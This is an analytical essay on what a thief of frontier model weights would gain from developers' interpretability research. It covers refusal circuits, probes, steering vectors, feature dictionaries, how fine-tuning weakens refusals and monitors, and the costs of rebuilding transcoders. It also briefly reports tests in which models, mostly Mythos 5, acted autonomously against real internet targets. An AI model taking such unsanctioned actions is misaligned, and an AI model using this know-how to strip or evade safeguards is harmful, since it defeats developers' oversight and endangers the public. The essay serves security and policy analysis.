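# What a thief of frontier model weights gains from the developer's interpretability research

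## What a weight thief takes and what stays with the developer

Interpretability research is the study of what happens inside an AI model while it produces an answer. The models are mostly large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Training sets the numbers that make up such a model rather than a programmer choosing them, so even the company that built it has to investigate how it works. Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI do this research on their own models and publish much of what they find, including diagrams of the steps by which a model reaches an answer, internal patterns that govern whether it refuses a request, and designs for detectors of dangerous use.

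Outside scientists, customers and regulators learn about a model's internals from those publications. Developers keep most frontier models (the most capable ones at a given time) on servers they control, but anyone who stole a copy could read the same publications. How much that would help depends on what the thief can already do with the copy alone.

### What the weights are

A model's weights are its learned numbers. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), a news account of security at OpenAI and Anthropic, describes them as numerical parameters that determine how the model processes information and generates responses. In the simplest case, one layer of a model multiplies a list of input numbers *x* by a table of weights *W* and applies a fixed function *f* to the result, giving *a* = *f*(*Wx*). Real layers are more elaborate, and a large model stacks many of them, each feeding the next.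 The intermediate numbers a model computes while processing a particular text, such as *a*, are its activations. *W* is the same for every user and every question, but *a* changes with the text, so a question about baking and a question about nerve gas produce different activations.

Much interpretability work consists of looking for structure in a model's activations. A customer who uses the model over the internet sees only its output text, but someone who has the weights can compute every activation for any text. A thief therefore gets the data this research relies on and would still have to interpret it.

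Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training, and can return to an earlier one if something goes wrong. The newsletter post *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) describes how a bug in one dataset taught Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models of 2026, to engage in bad behaviour that it was only supposed to learn to report. Anthropic went back to a point before that dataset and trained again from there. A thief usually has a single checkpoint and no earlier version to go back to or compare it with.

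Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. It shifts *W* somewhat but leaves most of what the model has learned intact, at a small fraction of the original training cost. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists several models made this way, including Claude Gov, a version for national security work that refuses fewer of the requests that arise in that work. A thief with the weights can fine-tune the model too.

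According to ProtoThema, the economic reason to steal weights is that the thief acquires many of the model's capabilities without spending billions of dollars on training. Anthropic's February report describes weights of multiple terabytes, and the thief would still need a cluster of data-centre chips and compatible software to run a model of that size. The stolen copy also gets no updates after the theft.

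A stolen model also keeps its faults. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a security commentator's reading of a later Anthropic document, describes tests that the UK AI Security Institute ran in July 2026 with live internet access and some of the usual safeguards off. The institute ran one challenge 122 times across several models. In ten of those runs, a model acted on its own against real targets on the internet, and Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. A thief who connects a stolen copy to the internet without the developer's controls is running it under similar conditions.

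People also use "stealing" for distillation, which means training one model on another model's outputs. According to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House science official Michael Kratsios both used the word for Chinese companies that train on answers from Claude and ChatGPT. Unlike a weight thief, a distiller gets some of the original's abilities in a different set of weights and never sees the original's activations.

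### Which safeguards travel with the copy

Developers train their models to decline some requests, and the tendency to refuse is stored in the weights, mixed in with everything else the model has learned. A stolen copy still refuses at first, but the thief can train it as freely as its developer could, and Claude Gov is evidence that further training can reduce refusals.

Most other safeguards are people, procedures or separate software on the developer's side. In October 2024, Anthropic (2023) added a plan with four layers of such safeguards to its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Access controls determine who may use the model and on what terms, with vetting for partners who need looser settings. Classifiers, which are separate machine learning models, check each request and each answer as it is generated. Slower monitoring reviews the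 traffic afterwards, and may use a cheap model to pick out cases for a stronger one. The fourth layer finds new jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what it was trained to refuse) and patches the defences against them. Probes also belong with these outer safeguards. A probe is a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input, but its parameters are not part of the model.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 illustrate the separation. Fable 5 is on general release, while only selected organisations may use Mythos 5. The two have identical weights, as rud.is points out, and differ in how much the classifiers around them block, so a thief who copied the weights of Fable 5 would also have Mythos 5.

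A mistake at Anthropic showed the same thing. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on traffic from the outside contractors who give feedback on the company's models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* called this the most serious matter in Anthropic's August report. Rud.is puts the number of people involved at roughly 50,000. One setting had switched off both the classifiers and the record of what they would have flagged, and the models kept answering. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it still had and found no evidence of concerning misuse. That is somewhat reassuring about the contractors but has little bearing on thieves, who would have gone to great trouble to get the model and would presumably have a use in mind.

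The developer's logs also stay behind. According to rud.is, Anthropic is moving toward keeping 30 days of data on its most capable models because a hacking campaign or a weapons project can consist of requests that look harmless one at a time. Requests to a stolen copy don't appear in those logs, and the thief doesn't have to get past the developer's classifiers because the copy runs without them.

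### Which files, and whose hands

In a weights-only theft, the thief has the weights and everything publicly available, including every paper the developer has published, but no internal research files. In a weights-and-files theft, the thief also has the developer's interpretability files, which are the research products specific to one checkpoint. These include dictionaries of features (single interpretable elements that a tool finds in the activations), the numbers that make up each probe, the thresholds at which a probe raises an alarm, and the labelled examples researchers used to build it.

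A thief could realistically take the weights alone or the weights and the research files. Anthropic's 2024 plan was to divide its systems by type of asset, so that a break-in at one would not open the others, and to give researchers tools that work without direct access to the weights. A thief could well get the weights but no files under that plan. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has since built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and plans to move more of its research into similar environments. That suggests some of the research is still less protected than those models. If so, a thief who can take the weights might find the files no harder to reach.

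The thief's own skills matter at least as much. A state laboratory with its own AI researchers can run the model, fine-tune it and train its own probes on the activations, but it may lack computing power. Transformer reports that Liang Wenfeng, who heads the Chinese developer DeepSeek, told his investors in remarks leaked in July 2026 that he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and could get 16,000. These figures illustrate the shortage and are not evidence that DeepSeek would steal anything. Stolen weights would spare a laboratory in that position the training run, and running a finished model for its own purposes takes far fewer chips than training one. The developer's interpretability papers would save the laboratory's staff some time on problems they could probably have worked through themselves.

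A criminal group that wants the model for fraud, extortion or break-ins but has no researchers is worse placed, because it has to rely on published methods and ready-made tools. A finished file might be much more useful to it than a paper, which is of limited use to people who cannot turn it into working code.

The gap between these two thieves is probably narrower than it was a few years ago, because the stolen model can do part of the research. thezvi reports that Mythos 5 scored 50.3% on a test of how far models can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, and that Model 2, which Anthropic uses only internally, scored 62.8%. Criminals with a copy of either would have a capable assistant for reading papers and writing code, but they would still need somebody who could tell a good result from a bad one.

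The same paper or file can be very useful to one thief and almost useless to another. The quantity to estimate is its marginal gain, meaning what it lets a given thief do beyond what the weights and ordinary methods such as fine-tuning already allow. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) applies a similar idea to people who abuse the company's hosted models. It uses "uplift" to mean how much more harm someone caused with AI than they would have without it, in speed, scale and depth.

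### How likely theft is

No theft of a frontier model's weights has been publicly confirmed. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert assessment for governments, reported no known case as of December 2025, and none appears to have come to light in the year since. The closest incident was in April 2026, when contractors at data-labelling companies obtained a key that let them use Anthropic's models, including the restricted Mythos Preview. According to rud.is, they could query the models but did not get the weights, and Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it.

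Anthropic later delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks, partly to protect its weights better. Mathur reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said neither a security incident nor any credible concern that one had occurred prompted the decision. *חשש בארה"ב*, from the Israeli news site ynet, notes that the Financial Times reported on weak defences at both companies in December 2026 but gave no evidence that Chinese hackers had taken either company's models. This is at most weak evidence that no theft occurred, because a government that had stolen weights would have good reason to keep quiet and the victim might not know.

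The main remaining evidence is the state of the defences. The usual standard for judging them comes from RAND (2024), a US research organisation, which described five categories of attacker and five security levels, each a set of measures for stopping one category. The categories differ widely in capability. For one of the 38 kinds of attack in the study, RAND estimated that an amateur would have less than a 20% chance of success and the most capable states more than 80%.

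A company at level 1 should be able to hold off amateurs, and one at level 2 should be able to hold off professionals who go after easy targets. Level 3 adds criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 covers the standard operations of leading state hacking agencies, and level 5 covers the top-priority operations of the most capable of those agencies. Some of the measures RAND recommended against the strongest states were not yet feasible when the study came out.

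The Financial Times reported on December 4, 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at level 3 or just below it, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the report, according to its story in Daily Sabah. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied the companies' security, told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully" at level 3 and that level 3 was well below what defending against a state like China requires, according to Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. She said that stronger protection would mean cutting systems off from outside networks and limiting employees' access, which could slow the companies' work.

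Anthropic does not dispute the central point. In its August 2026 risk report, as rud.is summarises it, the company claimed protection against criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate espionage. It did not claim protection against sophisticated insiders or state attackers with novel methods, and said that no frontier developer currently meets that standard. Its February report was more detailed, excluding state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and insiders who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights. RAND's level 3 is supposed to cover insiders, so that last exclusion may be partly why Rosen would not grant Anthropic even that level.

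It is hard to judge whether security against weight theft is improving. Amodei says that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. But rud.is reports that the company also expects security to get harder as its computing spreads over more sites and attackers improve faster than defences. Theft also becomes more tempting as developers block alternatives such as distillation. Stolen weights have also become more valuable. According to Gupta, US officials disclosed in late 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software that can break some encryption standards.

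A state is the thief most likely to get through such defences, and it can also afford its own researchers. A criminal group would more plausibly get the weights second-hand, if a state's copy leaked or somebody posted it online, and that copy might well come without the developer's research files.

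## When interpretability results transfer to a stolen copy

Interpretability research produces methods, findings and files. A method is a procedure that works on any model whose activations the user can compute. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two broad approaches. In reverse engineering, researchers take a network apart, propose a function for each part and test the proposal. In concept-based interpretability, they start from a concept, such as truth or danger, and look for whatever in the network corresponds to it. Training a probe is a concept-based method.

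A finding is a claim about one model, for example that a certain layer separates true statements from false ones. Findings also include Anthropic's circuits, which are diagrams of the steps by which a model reaches an answer. The files are interpretability files specific to one checkpoint, such as trained probes.

A thief who has the weights can use every published method. Whether the findings still hold and the files still work depends on how the stolen model relates to the one the researchers studied.

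### Directions, features and dictionaries

At each layer, the open model Llama-3.1-8B represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of 4,096 numbers, *h*, called activations. A direction is another list of the same length, *w*, that corresponds to a concept or behaviour. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives a score, *w*·*h*, for how strongly the concept is present. The simplest way to find a direction is to average the activations over texts that contain the concept and subtract the average over texts that don't.

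Researchers use directions both to read a model and to steer it. To steer, they add a multiple of *w* to *h* while the model runs, which pushes the output toward the concept. A direction that is good for reading may be poor for steering. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared the two uses in three open models. For truthfulness, the best direction for reading had only 21–64% of the steering effect of the simple difference between averages. For sentiment, the two directions steered about equally well. So someone who obtained a probe could use it to detect a concept, but not necessarily to steer the model well.

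Most current tools assume that each feature in the activations has its own direction. A feature dictionary is a long list of such directions, usually from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries in the list:

*z* = TopK(*W*ₑ(*h* − *b*)), *ĥ* = *W*ᵈ*z* + *b*

The columns of *W*ᵈ are the directions, and *z* gives the strength of each. TopK keeps the *k* largest strengths and sets the others to zero, so only a few features are active at once. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 65,536 features with *k* = 100, each on two billion tokens of text.

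*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a public set of dictionaries that covers every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models at five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2025) announced the release that December and hoped researchers would use it to debug models and work on problems such as jailbreaks and hallucinations. Each download is specific to a model's size and version. Gemma's weights are open, so using the dictionaries doesn't require stolen weights.

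Dictionaries also exist for closed models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, used its own dictionary of 2.1 million features for the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model.

 The paper lists the training settings, which anyone can reuse, but the dictionary itself is useful only to somebody who can compute GPT-4o's activations.

### Why an exact copy is a special case

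A probe made for one network works on an exact copy but can fail on a different network that has learned the same concept. Suppose the activations of networks A and B consist of just two numbers, and the concept lies along (1,0) in A and (0,1) in B. A text that contains the concept at strength 3 produces the activation (3,0) in A and (0,3) in B. A probe made for A, with weights *w* = (1,0), scores 1×3 + 0×0 = 3 in both A and an exact copy of A. In B it scores 1×0 + 0×3 = 0, although the concept is just as strong there. Steering fails in B too, because adding (2,0), which strengthens the concept in A, instead changes whatever B represents along its first axis.

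Training doesn't determine which number in a layer's activations represents which concept. If you swap two of these numbers and the weights that read them in the next layer, the network's outputs stay exactly the same, but a probe trained on the original to read those numbers fails. Two networks from separate training runs can differ this way in every layer. They often differ in width too, and then the probe's vector has the wrong length for the second network.

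Real models behave much like the example. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) compared vectors for the same emotions in different models that handle both images and text. In the pairs that included Ministral-3, the vectors were nearly at right angles (cosine similarity close to zero). Once the researchers had fitted a map between two models' activations, the vectors from one could steer the other. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) concludes that language and vision models agree approximately up to a rotation, which is also how A and B differ.

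Interpretability results apply to a stolen copy without adjustment, because the same weights produce the same activations, apart from tiny rounding differences between machines. They probably also apply after compression. A thief who is short of chips might quantise the weights, storing each one with fewer bits. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open models, froze the probes and tested them again after changes to the models. Duan measured AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. In 840 tests after quantisation, AUC never fell below 0.70, Duan's threshold for an unusable probe, and it dropped by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of tests.

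### When the publication concerns an older model

A new release may be a further-trained version of an older base model or the product of a new pretraining run (the long initial training on general text). There is good evidence that results transfer to further-trained versions. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four open base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a reasoning model. The 450 test prompts included harmless ones with alarming words, such as a question about killing a Python process. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35° in the successors, but the probes' AUC, initially about 0.9, changed by between −0.011 and +0.027.

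That is less damage than the angles suggest. If the turn were the only change and the two groups of prompts formed equal round clouds, a probe would keep cos *θ* of the separation between them, or 82–86% for the reasoning models. The probes kept 88–98%. A probe measures only movement along its own vector, so part of the turn was probably in directions that don't affect its output.

The alarm threshold transferred less well than the vector. On a separate set of prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless, the probes wrongly flagged 29–42% in the base models and 38–68% in the reasoning models. Anyone reusing such a probe would have to choose a new threshold.

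Dictionaries trained on a base model also work on its chat version. Galichin and colleagues tested theirs on the chat versions of six models and found reconstruction 7–8% worse, with about 5% due to the switch to chat text and 2–3% due to the change in the model. OpenAI likewise used its GPT-4o dictionary on versions of that model trained later. *Capsule Lens* (2026) tracked concept directions through 200 steps of reinforcement learning and found that those it plotted moved by a cosine distance of 0.018 to 0.033, or roughly 11° to 15°.

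Interpretability results are much harder to transfer to a model from a new pretraining run. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) gives evidence that shared origin matters, though it is indirect because the experiment tested training data rather than interpretability files. The experimenters gave a teacher model a liking for cats, had it write lists of numbers, and trained student models on the lists. A student from the same pretraining run as the teacher went from choosing cats 2% of the time to 68%. Students of other sizes in the same model family changed by less than four percentage points. The paper's explanation is that the numbers carry a steering vector that works in the teacher's coordinates.

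Nobody seems to have published a direct test of transfer from one generation of a frontier model to the next. The nearest evidence is in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026), which presents probes that don't depend on a model's coordinates. It describes each text by the angles between its activation and those of a fixed set of anchor texts. In the two-dimensional example, an anchor that also contains the concept has activation (2,0) in A and (0,2) in B, and its angle to the text is zero in both.

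The six models tested included both Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, and both Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2. On average, a probe from one model kept at least 85% of its above-chance performance on another, but results varied a lot. For probes that predicted the correct answer to general-knowledge questions, AUC (on a scale of 100) fell only from 96.2 to 95.9 on one benchmark but from 89.1 to 72.5 on another. A probe from an older closed model could therefore be of some use with a newer stolen one, but only if the developer built it in anchor-based form.

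### When the thief has fine-tuned the copy

A thief may fine-tune the copy to make it refuse less or perform better at some task. Duan's frozen probes did much worse after fine-tuning than after quantisation. Across 1,680 tests, 43–54% of the probes lost at least 0.05 AUC, depending on the type of fine-tuning, and nearly 14% became unusable. Across all the updates in the study, probes for personal information had large drops in 57% of tests, while probes that separate dangerous requests from harmless lookalikes had them in only 8%. Two of the seven fine-tuning conditions trained the models specifically on handling personal information, which probably accounts for part of the gap.

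Most of the information the probes relied on was still present in the fine-tuned model's activations. Duan ran unlabelled prompts through the original and fine-tuned models, fitted a map between the two sets of activations, and applied the old probes to the mapped activations. In a targeted test, this repaired all 111 damaged probes. A thief who fine-tunes a stolen model is well placed to do the same, because they can keep an unmodified copy.

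Other experiments found less damage. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) fine-tuned a model into 30 personas and trained a new truth probe on each. The new probes had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 with the original probe. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) took steering vectors that improve mathematical reasoning and swapped them between base, chat and mathematics versions of the same models. Most swaps still helped. Neither these studies nor Duan's fine-tuned a model to refuse less, so the damage in that case, which matters most here, is still somewhat uncertain.

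Whether dictionaries transfer to a fine-tuned copy depends on what one measures. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on several tasks and analyzed its activations with the public Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries. After 2,000 examples of a reasoning task, the activations at a late layer still had a cosine similarity of 0.960 with the originals, but the similarity of the dictionary readings was only 0.557. At an early layer, the similarity of the readings was 0.874. Part of the drop may come from the dictionaries' design, because a feature reads exactly zero below a threshold, so a small shift in the activations can switch it on or off.

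Galichin and colleagues similarly found that where a chat model's activations differed most from its base model's, their dictionaries still reconstructed the chat activations fairly well, but the two models shared only 10–50% of the active features. The dictionary's directions therefore remain useful after fine-tuning, but published findings about when a given feature is active become outdated.

### When the research used a different, open model

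Much interpretability research uses open models, and the thief may want to apply it to a stolen closed one. Vectors found in an open model don't carry over directly, but a fitted map can translate some of them. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), Chen, Merullo and colleagues translated vectors between models of the same family. They ran the same text through a smaller and a larger model and trained two linear maps to predict each model's activations from the other's.

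A probe trained on a 70-million-parameter model then did about as well on a 160-million-parameter model as a probe trained on the larger model. Steering vectors that change the language of a reply transferred between two Gemma models, but worked well for some languages and poorly for others. Whole dictionaries were better than random ones after transfer, but clearly worse than dictionaries trained on the larger model. Using them as a starting point for further training still saved 30–50% of the computation.

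Sadeghi and Becker tested the harder case of transfer between model families, using models of 8 to 12 billion parameters from Meta, Alibaba and Google. They fitted the maps on 12,800 neutral texts unrelated to the concepts. Translated probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. Translated steering vectors kept 44–93% of the effect, and in 11 of 12 cases they kept less than the probes did. Nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by the study's preset criteria, so the gap between probes and steering vectors is a tendency rather than a firm result.

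Most of these models are tiny by frontier standards. *VERS* (2026) tested larger ones, using a direction that shortens a model's reasoning and reduces its expressions of doubt. The direction came from a 1.7-billion-parameter model and, after mapping, worked in every larger Qwen3 model tested, up to 235 billion parameters. A more complex tool from the same small model describes activations in words and rebuilds them from the description. It recovered 33–39% of the variation in two larger models' activations, compared with 63% in the small model's.

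All these maps require activations from both models on the same texts. An outside researcher can't get them for a closed model, but a thief can run both the open model and the stolen one. If the thief has a file from the developer's own older model and that model is closed, the thief can't run it without its weights. Stored activations might also suffice, if the thief has the texts that produced them. Developers therefore have a reason to protect retired checkpoints and saved activations even after the model has lost its commercial value.

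### What reaches each thief

| The stolen copy, compared with the model in the research | Methods | Findings | Files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Work | Hold as published | Work unchanged |
| Newer, same pretraining run | Work | Mostly hold but need checking | Mostly work, with new thresholds |
| Newer, new pretraining run | Work | Suggest where to look | Mostly fail, except anchor-based probes |
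| Fine-tuned by the thief | Work | May be wrong about when features are active | Often degrade, but a map can repair probes |
| Unrelated to the open model studied | Work | Suggest where to look | Work in part, through a map |

If a thief steals only the weights, the last column applies only to published files. For a closed frontier model, these would mostly be files for other, open models, so the thief gets methods, findings of varying reliability and some vectors that need translating. The top row is more likely to apply if the thief also steals the developer's research files, because the current files should match the current checkpoint.

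Even there, the thief could have made much of the material from the weights. According to Tsatsos, a probe takes only a few hundred labelled examples to train. A dictionary takes far more computation and some skill, so a finished one would save the thief more work than a finished probe.

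## Published circuits

Feature dictionaries list the concepts in a model's activations, and circuit tracing looks for how those concepts affect one another and the model's answer. The best-known circuits in a commercial model come from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Its companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), describes the method in enough detail for others to copy it.

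### How researchers trace a circuit

Haiku has two main kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between tokens, and MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons) process the information at each token with many small units called neurons. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so a diagram made of neurons is usually hard to read. Anthropic's researchers therefore trained a replacement model that imitates the MLP layers using features that are easier to interpret.

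Their replacement model is built on a cross-layer transcoder. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, so it imitates a piece of the computation. In the cross-layer version, a feature that reads from one layer can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones:

*a*ₗ = JumpReLU(*E*ₗ*x*ₗ), *ŷ*ₗ = *D*₁ₗ*a*₁ + *D*₂ₗ*a*₂ + … + *D*ₗₗ*a*ₗ

Here *x*ₗ is the model's activations at layer *l*, *a*ₗ lists how strongly each feature is active, and *ŷ*ₗ is the predicted output of the MLP. JumpReLU sets every strength below a threshold to zero. Training adjusts the tables *E* and *D* to bring *ŷ*ₗ close to the real output, with a penalty that keeps most features inactive. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active at each token. Its reconstruction error was 21.7%.

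Those errors build up from layer to layer when the replacement model runs on its own. On a small research model with 18 layers, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original for only half of the test prompts. To study a particular prompt, the researchers add back whatever the transcoder missed and keep the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, the same as in the original. The corrected version then produces exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, though it may compute it differently.

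Once the attention patterns are fixed, the effect of one feature on another is the strength of the first feature multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. If a "Texas" feature has strength 4 and its connection to a "say Austin" feature has weight 0.5, it adds 2 to that feature's input. An attribution graph shows all these contributions as arrows from the words of the prompt, through the features, to the next token.

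Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. Pruning software typically removes 90% of the features while losing about 20% of the explanation. Researchers then read texts that activate the remaining features, label the features and group similar ones by hand. According to Lindsey and colleagues, someone with practice usually understands the graph in outline within one to two hours, before any follow-up tests.

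The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, researchers suppress or strengthen a group of features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

### Two circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku continued with "Austin". It might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might have worked out the state first and then the capital. In the attribution graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, and "capital" features activated features that lead the model to name a capital. Together, these two groups activated "say Austin". The graph also had a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so a memorised shortcut probably contributed too.

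The intervention results mostly matched the graph. When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features barely changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made Haiku output something other than a capital. In the most convincing test, the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a prompt about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento".

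The circuit behind refusals matters more for security. Lindsey and colleagues found many features for specific dangers, such as backdoors in software, that were active mostly in ordinary text. These fed into more general features that respond to many kinds of harmful request in conversation, which in turn activated features that lead to a refusal. Across 200 varied harmful prompts, several dozen features were consistently influential. This circuit is more complicated than the single refusal direction other researchers have described.

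Dictionaries trained only on pretraining text contained very few refusal features. The paper's hypothesized explanation is that the model learns about separate dangers in pretraining, and fine-tuning later connects them to a general feature for harmful requests.

### How much the method explains

The researchers estimate that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for roughly a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from these successes, and even they cover only a small fraction of what the model does with a prompt.

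Attention is one of the main gaps in these graphs. A graph includes the information that moves from one token to another but doesn't explain why the model moved it. When asked in a multiple-choice question when the Second World War ended, Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature that marks the correct option but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Refusals can depend on attention too. In a later study of Haiku in *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that stating a harmful purpose reduced the model's accuracy on 129 two-option questions from 100% to 48.1%, largely by affecting attention.

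The parts of the computation that the transcoder fails to reproduce appear in the graph as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. For an obfuscated malware request, almost all the nodes at the obfuscated words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. Features can also be too narrow. Twelve prompts led Haiku to say "during", but no single feature was active on all twelve.

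The graphs also match the original model only roughly. In the 18-layer model's graphs, the predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual effect of removing the first feature. That is good enough to suggest experiments, but the predictions were much less accurate for effects many layers later. Lindsey and colleagues warn that a safety audit with these tools could easily miss the computation that matters. A thief using them to plan changes to a stolen model could miss it too.

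### What Anthropic released and what it kept

Anthropic published both papers, the interactive graphs for its case studies, thousands of example displays for individual features, advice on building transcoders, and the code for the graph viewer. Two months later, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library that generates attribution graphs for popular open-weights models. Users can also run the library without writing code through Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' features.

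The library doesn't train replacement models, so users have to supply transcoders already trained for their model (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025, *circuit-tracer*). Hanna and colleagues tested the library on models of up to 14 billion parameters. Other groups soon filled part of this gap. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic and four other organisations including Google DeepMind, reproduced and extended the method. In August 2025, Lin announced open cross-layer transcoders and code for training them in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*.

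Anthropic does not appear to have released the replacement model for Haiku. The methods paper lists what it shares to help others replicate the work, and the trained transcoder isn't on the list. The 2025 library covers only open models. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit et al., 2026) notes that Anthropic has not released its training framework either.

A published graph has limited use even for someone who stole Haiku itself. It shows which texts activate a feature and how strongly that feature affects other features, but the vectors that locate the feature in Haiku's activations are in the unreleased transcoder. The thief could train a new transcoder, but it would probably divide the concepts somewhat differently, so the thief would have to match its features to the published ones by hand.

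### What a replacement model would cost to rebuild

The computation needed to train a cross-layer transcoder grows roughly in proportion to the number of features, the number of training tokens, the width of the model's activations and the number of layers. Ameisen and colleagues estimated this computation for two of Google's open Gemma models in hours on an H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. They also gave the number of features and tokens for Haiku, which allows a rough extrapolation from the Gemma estimates.

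| Model | Features | Training tokens | H100 hours | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 million | 0.3 billion | 136 | Actual run by Draye and colleagues |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | 210 | Estimate by Ameisen and colleagues |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | 3,844 | Estimate by Ameisen and colleagues |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 16 billion | About 123,000 | Extrapolation from Gemma 2 9B |

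The Haiku run used six times as many features as the larger Gemma example and 5.3 times as many tokens, so it would take about 32 times the computation if the two models had the same width and depth. Anthropic hasn't published Haiku's dimensions. If Haiku were twice as wide and twice as deep as the Gemma model, the figure would be four times as high. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 an hour for each chip, the run would cost about $300,000 to $1.2 million. It would take a cluster of 1,000 chips between five and 21 days.

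A current frontier model is presumably much larger than Haiku and would need more features for the same quality, so a few million dollars seems a reasonable guess for a single successful run. Failed runs, staff and storage would add to that. Draye and colleagues needed about 20 terabytes to store the activations of their one-billion-parameter model, or 4 terabytes after compression. For 16 billion tokens, the compressed activations of even that small model would exceed 200 terabytes. A thief can avoid storing activations by computing them during training, but this is slower if the training uses the same activations many times.

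These sums are large for a criminal group but small for a state.

### What changed in 2026

The thief may not need a replacement model. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits directly through the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, without training anything extra. They improved on earlier neuron-based work by measuring the neurons inside each MLP layer, before the layer mixes them into its output, and by using a better method to estimate each neuron's influence. The first change made the circuits about 100 times smaller. On a test of matching verbs to subjects, about 200 neurons accounted for nearly all of the model's behaviour.

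The researchers then repeated the Dallas example on Llama. The software picked out 257 influential neurons, and the researchers chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These formed six groups that matched the ones in Haiku. Suppressing the "Texas" group made Llama name the capitals of other states, as the same change had done in Haiku. One of the six groups had no effect on Llama's first choice of answer.

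This seems to conflict with the finding by Ameisen and colleagues that transcoders were clearly better than neurons. Arora and colleagues reply that the earlier comparison only discarded weakly active neurons and did not try tracing by influence. They tested models of up to nine billion parameters, so it is uncertain how well the approach works on a frontier model. They also had existing descriptions of Llama's neurons. A thief would have to generate new ones for the stolen model, although language models can write them. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the technique could help people produce harmful outputs by changing a model's internals, but they judge the work beneficial on balance.

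Other work has narrowed the gap around attention. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes an extension by the research group OpenMOSS that gives attention its own interpretable features and is available for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) further trained existing models of up to seven billion parameters until they used only about 0.4% of their attention connections. The models predicted text as well as before, and their circuits had up to 100 times fewer connections. A thief could do the same with stolen weights. The very clear circuits reported in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (leogao, OpenAI, 2025) come from models trained to have sparse weights, so they are of little help with a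 copy of an ordinary model.

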